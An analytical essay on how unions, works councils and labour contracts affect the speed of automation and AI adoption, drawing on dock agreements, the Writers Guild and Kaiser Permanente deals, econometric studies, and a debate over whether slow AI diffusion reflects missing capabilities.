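Workers can reduce investment in a technology without opposing it. The economist Paul Grout explained how in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (1984). Suppose a firm pays to install a new system, and its workers then demand half of what the system earns. The firm can't recover the installation cost, so it is in a weak position to refuse. A firm that expects this demand invests less. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

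Say the firm invests an amount *I*, the system brings in *V(I)*, and the workers take a share β of that. The firm is left with:

*profit = (1 − β) × V(I) − I*

The firm keeps investing until one more dollar brings it only one dollar back. If workers take half of the system's extra earnings, that last dollar must earn two dollars instead of one, so fewer projects are worth funding.

The table works this out for a system that brings in *V = 20√I*, with all amounts in thousands of dollars.

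| When the two sides settle the workers' share | Firm invests | System brings in | Workers get | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, because workers make no claim | 100 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| After the firm has invested | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Before the firm invests | 100 | 200 | 50 | 50 |

In the last row, both sides agree in advance that the firm will recover its investment and that they will split the rest equally. Compared with bargaining afterwards, the workers get the same $50,000 and the firm makes twice as much. The lack of a deal both sides can rely on, rather than the workers' share itself, cuts investment.

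Hold-up should matter less for an AI subscription than for a crane, because a firm can cancel a subscription next month. But much of the cost of AI lies in cleaning up data and reorganising work, and a firm can't recover that money. A union that can reopen the labour contract every three years could make a cautious firm hesitate to spend it.

### The West Coast docks

The 1960 West Coast agreement nearly matched the last row of the table. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers would pay $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already set aside, regardless of how much they saved. If the union broke the deal by stopping work, employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of the yearly payment.

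In return, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) let employers change working methods and use labour-saving machines, as long as this didn't endanger workers or speed up the individual's work. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, reports that under the old rules, cargo that arrived on a pallet might have to touch the dock, come off its pallet and go back onto one before it could move on. The customary crew in the hold was eight men per hatch, and the agreement cut the minimum to four.

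The ILWU had practical reasons to agree. Trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo from ships, and the union feared that if it resisted, the government would impose something worse. In 1957 its leaders informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that members had in the work rules. The phrase implies that workers own their work rules, so an employer can buy them but shouldn't simply take them.

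The fund guaranteed members a minimum number of paid hours if machines reduced their work, but not if a decline in trade did. It also paid for benefits such as early retirement. Only fully registered dockworkers and clerks qualified, so the deal did much less for workers without full registration.

#### What happened to the technology

Employers had paid for the freedom to mechanise but were slow to use it, so for a time the union pushed them to mechanise faster. The union complained that they were getting more output by making men carry heavier loads instead of buying machines. According to Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023), Harry Bridges, the union's president, told employers in 1963 that he intended to make machines compulsory. The shipping lines didn't want to spend the money, but in 1965 an arbitrator ordered them to provide more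 forklifts and winches.

The tons of cargo handled per hour of work then rose more than fivefold. Keesling gives an index of 100 for 1960, 131 for 1965, 240 for 1970 and 561 for 1977. Hours of work rose from about 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966 because trade was growing, and later fell to 12 million in 1977.

The agreement probably explains only part of the rise in tons handled per hour. That figure grew by about 5.5% a year in the first five years, when the work rules had just changed, and by about 13% a year over the next 12, when containers became the norm. Keesling warns that the index doesn't account for changes in the type of cargo, and a ton of coffee takes far less work to handle in a steel container than in sacks. Shipping containers would have come to the West Coast without the agreement, though perhaps later and after more strikes.

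Lincoln Fairley, the ILWU's research director at the time, compared the two coasts in a book that Air Freight News summarises. Between 1960 and 1970, the number of registered West Coast dockworkers fell by 10%, from 16,002 to 14,381. On the East and Gulf Coasts, where the dockworkers' union resisted the new methods more, it fell by 35%, from 27,998 to 18,197. This suggests that resistance didn't save jobs, but West Coast ports also benefited from booming trade with Asia. Fairley had also helped to negotiate the agreement, so he wasn't a neutral judge of it.

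The employers gained more financially from the agreement than the workers did. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, puts the employers' savings at about $200 million by 1966. The $29 million fund was about 15% of that, although union members also won pay rises.

Bargaining continued after the deal. The 1966 renewal dropped the pay guarantee and offered older men $13,000 to retire. In 1971 the union went on strike for 134 days, partly over who would handle containers. It won a guarantee of 36 paid hours a week, which employers financed with a charge of $1 a ton on some containers.

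Later contracts followed the same pattern. In 2002, the union accepted scanners and remote cameras that would eliminate hundreds of clerical jobs, in return for better pensions and fully paid family health insurance (Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck*). The union had insisted that it did not oppose modernisation, as long as its members did any new work it created (Labor Notes' *Longshore Union Calls It a Win*). Today the West Coast is the only US coast with fully autonomous cranes. At one terminal in Long Beach, driverless trucks and cranes have entirely replaced human operators.

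The employers' account, the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*, presents this history as proof that both sides gain. It argues that productive terminals attract more cargo, which creates jobs throughout the supply chain. That may well be true, but a crane operator who has just lost a job on the docks isn't helped by new jobs in inland warehouses.

### The East Coast docks

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts, is much more hostile to automation. It struck for three days in October 2024 and went back to work after employers promised a 62% pay rise over six years, which lifts the top hourly wage from $39 to $63, according to Fortune (2025). The two sides then argued over automation for another three months.

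Port operators and shipping companies said that American ports were falling behind more automated ones, such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union, replied that automated terminals around the world "consistently lag behind in productivity". It pointed to a New Jersey terminal where daily truck movements through the gates had risen from 1,500 to nearly 10,000, with people still doing the work. Neither argument is strong evidence about automation's effect on productivity, because Rotterdam differs from American ports in many other ways, and the New Jersey terminal might have done even better with more automation.

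The dispute centred on cranes that stack containers in the yard. These cranes do part of each movement on their own, and a worker watching a video feed does the rest, so one person can look after several cranes. Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, wrote that 95% of the cranes' work was fully automated and that they were about "job elimination", not safety or productivity (Recycling Today, 2025).

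The resulting contract treats full and partial automation differently. Employers still can't install equipment that is "devoid of human interaction". Any other new technology needs the union's agreement or an arbitrator's decision. But employers may expand their use of semi-automated cranes if they add one union job for each crane. USMX and the ILA's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) keeps these terms in force until 30 September 2030.

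A requirement to hire one worker per crane works like a tax on cranes. Suppose a crane runs three shifts a day and replaces one operator on each. The employer saves three wages but has to pay one new worker, so the crane still pays for itself if two wages a year cover its cost. The requirement would stop only purchases that pay off with three wages saved but not with two. It also doesn't preserve the old job, because in New Jersey the new workers will maintain the cranes rather than drive them.

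The Port of Virginia seems to find these terms acceptable, since Labor Notes reports that the port plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already has. The ban on full automation probably holds back technology, because fully autonomous cranes already work in Long Beach and no East Coast port may install them. The contract may even have helped partial automation by replacing an open-ended dispute with known terms.

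### Hollywood writers

The best-known union agreement about generative AI ended a 148-day strike by the Writers Guild of America in September 2023. Under the contract, a studio can't treat an AI system as a writer or use AI-written material to reduce a human writer's credit. The studio must tell writers if it gives them any AI-produced material. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't make them use it.

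The agreement allows AI in the writers' room but removes one of the main benefits of replacing writers, because a studio that starts from a chatbot's draft still has to treat the person who fixes it as the writer. It also lets writers choose whether to use AI, so a better model could spread quickly among them if they found it useful, without a change to the contract.

A contract clause that protects one occupation can leave employers free to automate related work. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with Hollywood studios covers only writing, and it left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts. A year later, Lionsgate gave the AI company Runway access to its film library to build a custom video model.

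### Kaiser Permanente

In theory, unions can also speed up adoption. Workers who trust that they'll keep their jobs have less reason to resist, and they know things about the work that managers and software suppliers don't. Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital operator with more than 240,000 employees, is trying this on a large scale.

*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how Kaiser negotiated over AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its staff. Seventeen representatives from each side met six times between May and August 2025, for more than 150 hours in total. Managers stressed that AI and their competitors were moving fast, and said that busy union representatives might struggle to assess unfamiliar technology in time. The unions replied that leaving workers out caused the delays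 managers wanted to avoid, because nobody found the design flaws until the hospital had bought the tool.

The hardest question was when workers should get involved. The unions wanted a say from "inception", when managers are still deciding which problem to solve. Managers thought the start of implementation was often more realistic. One manager warned that nobody could define inception, so putting the word in the contract would lead to endless grievances.

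Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) creates a task force of five union and five management members to discuss large AI projects, make recommendations and advise on training. Kaiser's roughly 3,500 "unit-based teams", where staff and managers from one department work on improvements together, are also meant to suggest uses for AI. Kaiser must tell the unions before it uses new AI to monitor productivity or performance. The agreement lists "accelerated" implementation as an expected outcome, which is unusual wording for a union agreement about automation.

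The unions can give input on Kaiser's use of AI but cannot veto it. Employee input "may include" everything from identifying problems to evaluating results, and people will be able to intervene in AI's decisions "as appropriate". Workers who think Kaiser has broken the monitoring rule can complain only under their local contracts, not through the national agreement's dispute procedures. The task force can do little except complain if managers ignore its advice.

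Job security hardly came up, because Kaiser and its unions had negotiated protection against layoffs caused by restructuring or new technology soon after they formed their partnership in 1997. Kochan and colleagues say this protection proved especially helpful when Kaiser introduced electronic medical records. It also let the unions focus on how AI would work. An employer that copied the task force without the job guarantee might get a very different reaction.

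Managers argued that the law already makes licensed staff responsible for their decisions, so the contract needn't guarantee their right to overrule AI. Union members asked what that meant for everyone else. A receptionist who knows that the system has booked the wrong kind of appointment can't cite a licence to support her objection, as a nurse could.

#### Does a voice really speed things up?

MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* (2026) says researchers found that workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives reassured them. The full report, however, attributes this claim to union representatives, who made it during the talks, and says managers seemed to accept it. The claim is reasonable, but the representatives had an interest in making it, and nobody measured the effect.

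Before observing the talks, Kochan presented his ideas about worker involvement to both sides, and the agreement closely resembles those ideas. Both sides could comment on a draft of the report. The researchers sat in on the unions' private meetings but not the managers'.

The partnership came under strain over pay. In *We will not be divided! It's time for a fair contract!*, the Alliance of Health Care Unions accuses Kaiser of walking away from national bargaining in December 2025. In a memorandum the following March, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions (2026) kept the job guarantee in force but left open which other subjects they would settle nationally and which locally. Union members ratified 52 new contracts that April, after nearly 11 months of bargaining (Holmes and Peasnall (2026), in *Alliance union agreements ratified*).

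All of this evidence concerns the negotiation. To find out whether the agreement makes AI spread faster at Kaiser's hospitals than at hospitals without one, researchers would need data on which AI tools Kaiser's hospitals install and how soon staff start using them.

### A refusal in Ontario

Many unions ask for much less than this and don't get it. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union wanted hospitals to give notice whenever they expected to use AI. Hospital workers in Ontario can't legally strike, so a three-member arbitration board decided their contract terms. The board rejected the proposal in August 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). Its ruling covers 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals.

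The board reasoned that the workers' contract already had an article on technological change broad enough to cover AI. The workers therefore kept some protection but did not get the early warning they had asked for. It's less clear that the article applies when a hospital is only planning to try out an AI tool. By the time the effects on jobs are obvious, the hospital may have signed with a supplier.

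The union's president, JP Hornick, said members don't want AI "rolled out without workers' voices being present". Another large union, the Canadian Union of Public Employees, goes further and wants to ban emotion recognition at work and decisions made entirely by AI, and to stop employers from giving its members' work to AI. It tells its local branches that no single clause can do all this, and advises them to build up protections over several rounds of bargaining. That is slow compared with the pace of AI, since several generations of models will come out during a two-year contract like the one in Ontario.

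### How common are AI clauses?

The best figures come from a survey of 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025, published in Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). About 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, such as software that tracks keystrokes or assigns shifts. The most common provision, reported by 23%, required employers to notify workers before introducing such tools, and 18% said their employer had to explain how it would use the data.

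The true share could be a lot higher, because 42% of members didn't know what their contract said. Among those who gave an answer, about two thirds reported a provision. The survey didn't check these answers against the contracts, so some may be wrong.

More surprisingly, members with older contracts were more likely to report these provisions. Among members whose union last negotiated in 2021 or earlier, 51% reported at least one, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Most of the older contracts predate ChatGPT, so many of these clauses can't have been a response to generative AI. Members were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a provision if their union had prepared to strike, which fits the idea that employers don't concede such clauses without pressure.

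Few of these provisions would do much to slow the spread of AI, because they deal with how employers watch and manage people. An insurer could follow all of them and still use a chatbot for half of its claims work. The survey didn't cover clauses that forbid replacing workers.

### Where unions are strong

Unions can use most of these methods only where they have members. In the United States, 9.9% of employees belonged to a union in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rate was 32.2% in the public sector and 5.9% in the private sector. Within the private sector, it was about 16% in transportation and warehousing and under 2% in finance.

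Finance is one of the industries where AI has spread furthest. Unions are rare in most office work, so they can't be the main reason an American accounting firm or software company makes little use of AI. They have much more influence in ports, hospitals, schools and government. Professional licensing also binds doctors, lawyers and accountants who have never joined a union.

Membership understates the reach of unions in some other countries. In France, for example, only about one in ten employees belongs to a union, but collective agreements cover nearly all employees.

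Even a strong union may have no power over adoption in its employer's foreign factories. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea declared that no humanoid robot could enter the company's plants without a labour agreement. Hyundai had just announced that it would use the robots from 2028, starting with a factory in the US state of Georgia, where the union has no members.

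## How much does labour organisation change the speed of adoption?

Organised workers have in some cases delayed the adoption of a machine for years, but statistical studies find little or no delay at a typical employer. Most of these studies cover industrial robots in Europe, and there is very little direct evidence on AI.

The studies measure three different outcomes: whether a firm adopts a technology, how soon it does so, and who is harmed by it. People often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. For example, if a union protects every welder's job at a car plant when robots arrive, and the plant stops hiring young welders, the union has shifted the harm from current welders to young job seekers without delaying the robots.

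### Why simple comparisons mislead

Firms with a union or works council differ from other firms in many ways, most obviously in size. In 2015, works councils covered 9% of workers in German plants with 5 to 50 employees and 89% in plants with more than 500 (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025, *Organized Labor Versus Robots*). Large plants are also more likely to use robots.

Works councils can appear to increase the use of robots even when they have no effect, if large plants are more likely to have both. Suppose that, of 1,000 plants, 900 are small and 100 are large. Councils exist at 9% of the small plants and 89% of the large ones, while 5% of the small plants and 30% of the large ones use robots. If councils have no effect on robot use, about 18% of the plants with a council will have robots, more than three times the 5% share among plants without one.

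Researchers can solve this by comparing plants of the same size. They can also match plants by age and industry, but not by things that nobody records, such as how well managers and staff get on.

Automation also changes union membership, so causation can run from adoption to unions. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) estimated union density (the share of workers who belong to a union) for regions of 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. When a region's exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread), its union density fell by about 0.34 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of density were 10 percentage points, density would fall by about 3.4 points.

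Union membership fell because jobs moved from heavily unionised industries to less unionised ones. Agnolin and colleagues found no clear evidence that it fell within the industries that installed the most robots. If regions with many robots had weak unions at the end of the period, that wouldn't show that strong unions keep robots out, because the robots could have arrived before the unions weakened.

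With AI, the bias could be in either direction. American union membership rose by 463,000 in 2025 to 16.5 million, the highest in 16 years, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody has established that fear of AI contributed to the rise, but if it did, a later study might find that unionised firms use more AI only because their workers had organised in response to it. Agnolin and Gonzalez Rostani write in *When Technology Manages* that AI's consequences for unions "remain poorly understood".

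### Dearer labour speeds up automation

Minimum wages avoid some of these problems because the state sets them rather than individual firms. They also isolate one effect of unions, which is to make labour more expensive.

Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, found that a 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by American manufacturers by about 8%. They followed roughly 240,000 single-site firms from 1992 to 2021 and counted a firm as an adopter once it began importing robots (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*). Their preferred estimate, 8.4%, comes from comparing firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which share a local economy but have different minimum wages.

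The 8% is relative to the average adoption rate, so it's smaller than it sounds. If 100 out of 10,000 firms would have adopted robots anyway, a 10% higher minimum wage raises that number to 108.

Import records miss any robot that a firm bought from an American distributor. Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) criticise border comparisons in *Re-Evaluating the Cross-Border Evidence on Minimum Wage Effects*. They argue that neighbouring counties often belong to different local labour markets, and that this biased a well-known study of restaurant jobs. Their criticism doesn't show that the robot estimate is wrong, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues got almost the same result when they compared whole states. Lichtenberg also describes studies from Turkey, China and Germany with similar findings.

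A union that wins a pay rise gives its employer the same reason to automate as a higher minimum wage does. The effect could be stronger, since a union contract can raise pay for the whole workforce, not just the lowest-paid. But a union can also bargain over the use of machines. The wage studies therefore show one way that unions speed up automation, but not whether it outweighs their other effects.

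### Do works councils keep robots out?

Findeisen and colleagues found no systematic difference between German plants with and without works councils in how likely they were to use robots or to adopt them for the first time. Their data come from a representative yearly survey of about 15,000 workplaces, which asked in 2019 about robot use since 2014.

The number of robots didn't differ clearly either. Among 187 plants that had recently adopted their first robots, the average was 8 robots per 100 workers, and plants with a council had 0.6 more than similar plants without one. The margin of error runs from about 1 fewer to 2 more, so a small reduction is possible but a large one is unlikely.

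Plants with councils did buy different robots. Their share of large robots that work behind a safety fence, which tend to be more productive, was 17 percentage points higher than among adopters without a council. The table shows two other differences between the two groups.

| Lead of plants with a works council | Before first robots | During adoption | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (value added) per worker | 12% | 16% | 30% |
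| Share of workers in training | 5 points | 15 points | 7 points |

Findeisen and colleagues suggest that councils make it costlier to replace people, so managers invest only in robots that bring a large gain. If that were the whole explanation, plants with councils should have fewer robots, because managers would reject those that bring a small gain. The data show no such difference, though 187 plants are too few to rule out a small one. The researchers say that this comparison of plants doesn't establish cause and effect. A well-run company, for example, might have both a council and better robots.

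#### Evidence from the rest of Europe

In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) analysed a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European Union workplaces. After adjusting for size, age, industry, country and other differences, they found that workplaces with a union, works council or similar body were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use data analysis tools. About 7% of all workplaces used robots and 45% used data analysis tools, so the robot gap is fairly large in relative terms.

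The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't establish whether representation or technology came first. For a better test, Belloc and colleagues used an Italian law that lets workers set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. A firm with 16 employees is otherwise much like one with 15, so a sudden jump in technology use at that size would probably come from the right to organise. They found no clear effect on robots, but representation raised investment in advanced digital tools by about 6 percentage points.

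The Italian results change with the statistical method and the type of technology. They also apply to firms with about 15 employees, so they may not hold for a workplace as large as a car factory. Still, neither test supports the idea that representation slows the adoption of technology.

The same pattern could arise if representation raises wages and employers respond by using more machines. Belloc and colleagues doubt this explanation. The Italian firms just above the threshold hadn't cut jobs, and they did more training. In the wider survey, the link between representation and technology mostly disappeared after the researchers accounted for representatives' influence over training and the organisation of work. This fits the view that staff who have a say help make new tools useful.

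Belloc and colleagues cite less favourable evidence from earlier German research, in which works councils were associated with less digital technology, except where many employees did physically demanding work. Workers may be more willing to accept technology that spares them heavy lifting than technology that reduces their control over their schedules.

American unions might also have a worse effect than European works councils. Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025), in *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes*, conclude that the pay gains of American unions often come with reduced investment and productivity. They work at the Mercatus Center, which favours free markets, but their conclusion fits the theory of hold-up. German works councils have no mandate to bargain over wages directly, so German employers have less reason to fear hold-up. The studies of hold-up that Belloc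 and colleagues review have mixed results.

### How soon do firms automate?

Many firms may eventually automate whether or not they have a union, so a study that counts adopters at only one date can miss any delay that unions cause. Very few studies have measured this delay.

The closest long-run evidence comes from *Technological Change and Unions* (Huetsch, 2024), which compares American metropolitan areas since 1980. Routine manual occupations are especially easy to automate, and employment in them at first fell faster where more of their workers belonged to unions. Less unionised areas slowly caught up from 2000, and by 2020 the gap had mostly closed.

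One would expect the opposite if unions simply preserved jobs by delaying machines. Huetsch's explanation is that unions make layoffs expensive, so a firm that expects in 1980 to automate in 1990 stops hiring right away to have fewer workers to dismiss later.

The study, however, measures jobs and wages, not when firms bought machines. If Huetsch is right, employment can fall well before the machines arrive, so an early loss of jobs isn't evidence of early adoption. Huetsch includes adoption in an economic model, but chose one of its main settings to match the faster decline in unionised areas during the 1980s, so the model's agreement with that decline isn't independent evidence for the explanation. Cities with strong unions in 1980 also tended to depend on heavy industry, which had other troubles in that decade.

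In one case, New York's newspaper typographers, who set type for printing, held off automation for more than a decade, according to Parker's *Adapt or Resist* (2022). Parker compared them with the large American industrial unions of 1950 to 1975, which cautiously accepted automation.

Parker's explanation is that the typographers' union represented a single occupation, so automation threatened nearly all its members. An industrial union also represents people whose jobs are safe and who may gain if the company becomes more profitable. On this theory, a union of translators would fight translation software much harder than a hospital union in which translators are a few members among thousands. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they show that the effect can be very large in a few places even when the average is near zero.

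### Who bears the cost?

The studies agree much more about who loses from automation. Findeisen and colleagues matched production workers at plants that adopted robots with similar workers at plants that didn't, and compared the results for plants with and without councils. Councils raised a worker's chance of staying at the plant by about 4 percentage points. They also prevented pay cuts for workers in routine manual jobs, whose wages ended up about 3.5% higher than without a council.

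Job protection mattered only where employers could easily find replacements, because firms kept their workers anyway where labour was scarce. Plants with councils also hired significantly fewer people around the time they adopted robots, and total employment was no different. The councils helped existing workers, partly at the expense of people who might otherwise have been hired.

Huetsch found a similar shift in the United States. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of workers under 30 in routine manual jobs fell by an extra 11% in a highly unionised area compared with a weakly unionised one. Their wages also fell by an extra 9% relative to the average for such jobs.

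*Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) studied 28 countries from 1998 to 2019 and found that robots were associated with larger losses of industrial jobs for young and less educated workers where unions were strong. This points in the same direction, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison within one country because countries also differ in schools, welfare systems and much else.

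*Mitigating the impact of robotisation on the European labour markets* (2026) examines how unions change the effects of robots, using records of 24.5 million workers in 15 European countries between 2006 and 2018. Its measures of labour organisation are union density and the share of workers under collective agreements. The study can't settle how fast firms adopt robots, because it examines what happens after adoption.

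### Unions and AI

*Labor Unions and AI Investment* (Park, Lee and colleagues) is the most direct study of unions and AI. It examines how investment changed at American public companies after their workers unionised. Unionisation was associated with more cautious investment in AI, especially where employees felt insecure in their jobs. It also strengthened the link between AI investment and market value, particularly at firms with good labour relations.

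The published summary doesn't give the size of either effect, and the paper is still under review. In an earlier version, *From Resistance to Collaboration*, Park and colleagues wrote that unionisation "constrains" AI investment. They now make the weaker claim that it "is associated with" caution. They also base their measure of investment on "human capital", which usually means counting employees with AI skills. A company that hires no AI specialists but buys a chatbot for all its staff could appear to have invested nothing.

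Germany offers some evidence that AI can spread quickly in firms with works councils. For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) interviewed managers at 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. The share with at least one AI application in regular use rose from 50% to 62%. Part of this rise may come from the change in sample, because among the 160 companies that took part both times, use rose by only 1 to 4 percentage points in IT, sales and administration, though it rose by 11 points in research and development.

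Every company in the survey had a works council, so the survey can't show whether AI would have spread faster without one. The sample also leaves out small businesses and concentrates on industries where AI is promising. About half the councils reported a cooperative relationship with management, while the other half said management didn't regularly involve them. Comparing how fast AI spreads in these two groups would be useful, though companies with good labour relations probably differ in other ways too.

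The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project should provide better evidence by combining German company records with new employer surveys, but it runs until September 2028. Worker voice in AI adoption is "largely unstudied", according to the project's description.

### Why robots are a poor guide to chatbots

Management has to choose, pay for and install an industrial robot, which gives a union or works council an obvious opportunity to object. But an office worker can open a free chatbot in a browser, and the employer and works council may never know.

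Representatives can therefore block a company's official AI system without stopping its staff from using AI. The delay would look larger in a survey that counts paid subscriptions than in one that asks workers what they use. Blocking the official system would still limit what staff can do with AI, since a private chatbot account can't reach the company's customer records or approve an insurance claim.

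Some differences between AI and robots would make the effect on AI larger. German works councils have a stronger legal say over monitoring than over the purchase of machines, and AI software often records what employees do. Companies also keep changing their AI systems. For a robot that lasts 12 years, a six-month delay for talks equals about 4% of its working life. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can finish more than triples in those six months.

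The firm can catch up by buying the newer model when the talks end. But if the agreement covers only one model, the firm may have to negotiate again a few months later. An agreement that covers a type of use, such as drafting letters, would avoid most of this delay.

Robots have also mostly replaced routine manual work. Generative AI often helps people with part of their job, so they may want it even if their union is wary. Among works council members in the German survey, the share who thought employees' acceptance of AI was high rose from 28% to 40% in a year.

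### How long a delay?

None of the studies estimates the average delay in months, but a rough estimate is possible. Belloc and colleagues found gaps of 3.8 and 6 percentage points in the adoption of digital tools, both in favour of workplaces with representation. If a technology spreads by 12 points a year, as AI did in the German survey, those gaps equal about four and six months. If unions had an equally large effect in the other direction, the typical delay would be about four to six months.

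The effect on a whole economy also depends on how many workers are covered:

*average delay = share of workers covered × delay at their employers*

The table applies three possible delays to American union members and to German workers with a works council, who made up about 41% of the country's workers in 2015.

| Workers covered | 6-month delay | 2-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
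| US private sector (5.9%) | 11 days | 6 weeks | 7 months |
| All US workers (10%) | 18 days | 10 weeks | 1 year |
| German workers with a works council (41%) | 2.5 months | 10 months | 4 years |

The last column is an extreme case, since nothing suggests that unions delay technology by a decade at every workplace they cover. The formula also assumes that unions don't change how quickly other employers adopt technology. A non-union firm might automate more slowly to avoid provoking its staff into organising, or faster to escape a future union. A port or hospital can also slow many businesses that depend on it, so its share of workers understates its importance.

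The evidence is consistent with unions causing no delay at a typical employer, and a delay of more than about a year would be surprising. Delays of several years are realistic where one well-organised occupation controls a step that the employer can't work around, as the typographers did. In the American private sector as a whole, unions probably delay AI adoption by weeks.

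## Is slow adoption really a sign of missing capability?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks AI is spreading slowly because it can't do the work yet. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he calls slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities", where "cope" is slang for a comforting excuse. If he is right, barriers inside firms and the influence of unions matter much less, and a large enough vertical gain will spread AI through the economy with little help.

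### The argument from hiring

Patel points out that firms hire people all the time, even though employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. An AI system that could replace a knowledge worker (someone who works mainly with information) would spare them most of this trouble. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever its other copies had learned. A firm that was happy with one copy could start a hundred more. Firms should therefore adopt such a system faster than they hire people. Patel sees no sign of this outside coding, so he concludes that current systems can't do the job.

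The comparison with people comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. In a passage that Patel quotes, Byrnes argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do the things that let skilled, entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately. *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re* (Byrnes, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can do what ambitious adults do without supervision, such as founding companies and learning new skills. Someone had to redesign the factory before an electric motor was useful, whereas an ambitious immigrant looks for an opening and works out how to fill it.

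Byrnes wrote in August 2025 that no such system existed yet. In replies to readers of *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re*, the forum version of the essay, he calls AGI "something entirely new", distinct from labour automation as economists know it. This supports Patel less than it seems to, because if only AGI escapes the usual pattern, AI that falls short of it may well spread like older technologies and face the same barriers.

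Slow adoption can therefore show, at most, that AGI hasn't arrived. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) that this is entirely different from claiming that barriers to adoption don't matter. A firm could leave most of what current models can do unused, even though those models can't fully replace any worker.

### Learning on the job

Patel thinks the most important missing capability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model for that. They probably could, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job contains many such small judgements. A person can learn them from experience and a few corrections, but nobody would build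 a separate training process for each one.

Patel also points out that developers pay for practice environments in which models rehearse tasks such as browsing the web or building a spreadsheet. He argues that they wouldn't bother if they expected models to learn such things at work soon. This is weak evidence because, as Patel concedes, it makes sense to teach a model to use a browser once instead of leaving every customer to do it. In *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), Patel put his argument to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who replied that the aim is to train on enough different tasks that models also improve at ones they have never practised.

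The two also disagreed about whether AI needs to learn on the job. Amodei said a coding agent can read a whole codebase at once, and so skip the months a new programmer spends getting to know it. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of what a newcomer needs is already in the code. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's. When he asked models to pick the best clips from a transcript, they did perhaps "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he had no lasting way to teach them to do better.

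But someone could write down what the editors know. Mowshowitz bets that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, could do most of the job if Patel gave it as much attention over six months as he would give a new editor and kept many notes on his preferences.

The two explanations of slow adoption overlap when a job depends on unwritten knowledge. That knowledge keeps AI out of the job until either the model learns it as a new employee does or the firm writes it down. Patel would call the model's inability to learn this way a missing capability, while an economist would call writing the knowledge down a complementary investment. Both descriptions are correct, but a model that learned on the job would cost the firm far less than writing everything down, which is why such a model might spread so fast.

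When Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, a manager would have sent back everything the models produced, which fits Patel's account. A new employee whose work was sent back would hear what was wrong and do better the next week.

In the full text of his essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel gives another reason why impressive models might earn little. The best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so comparing a model with a typical worker exaggerates its value. Suppose 10 of a firm's 100 salespeople bring in half its sales. If the firm replaced all 100 with copies of a model as good as the average of the other 90, it would lose 44% of its sales. But if the model matched the top ten, sales could rise fivefold, provided there were enough customers.

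### What a new employee has that AI lacks

A new employee can sign a contract and hold a licence, and can lose both. An accountant who steals from a client may go to prison, which gives her employer and the client some reason to trust her. An AI system has no such legal standing, so someone at the firm has to answer for what it does.

Employers also know roughly what mistakes people make. People get tired, rush through dull work and forget things, and firms have had a long time to design checks for this. AI's mistakes are less familiar and occur in less expected places. But this reply partly supports Patel's point, because unpredictable mistakes are a defect in the system, and a better model would make fewer of them.

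Accountability may be easier to provide than it seems. An AI supplier could promise to pay for its system's mistakes, much as a contractor can take responsibility for its staff's work. That promise would cost less as systems became more capable, so part of the legal barrier would shrink, although a promise to pay can't replace criminal penalties such as prison.

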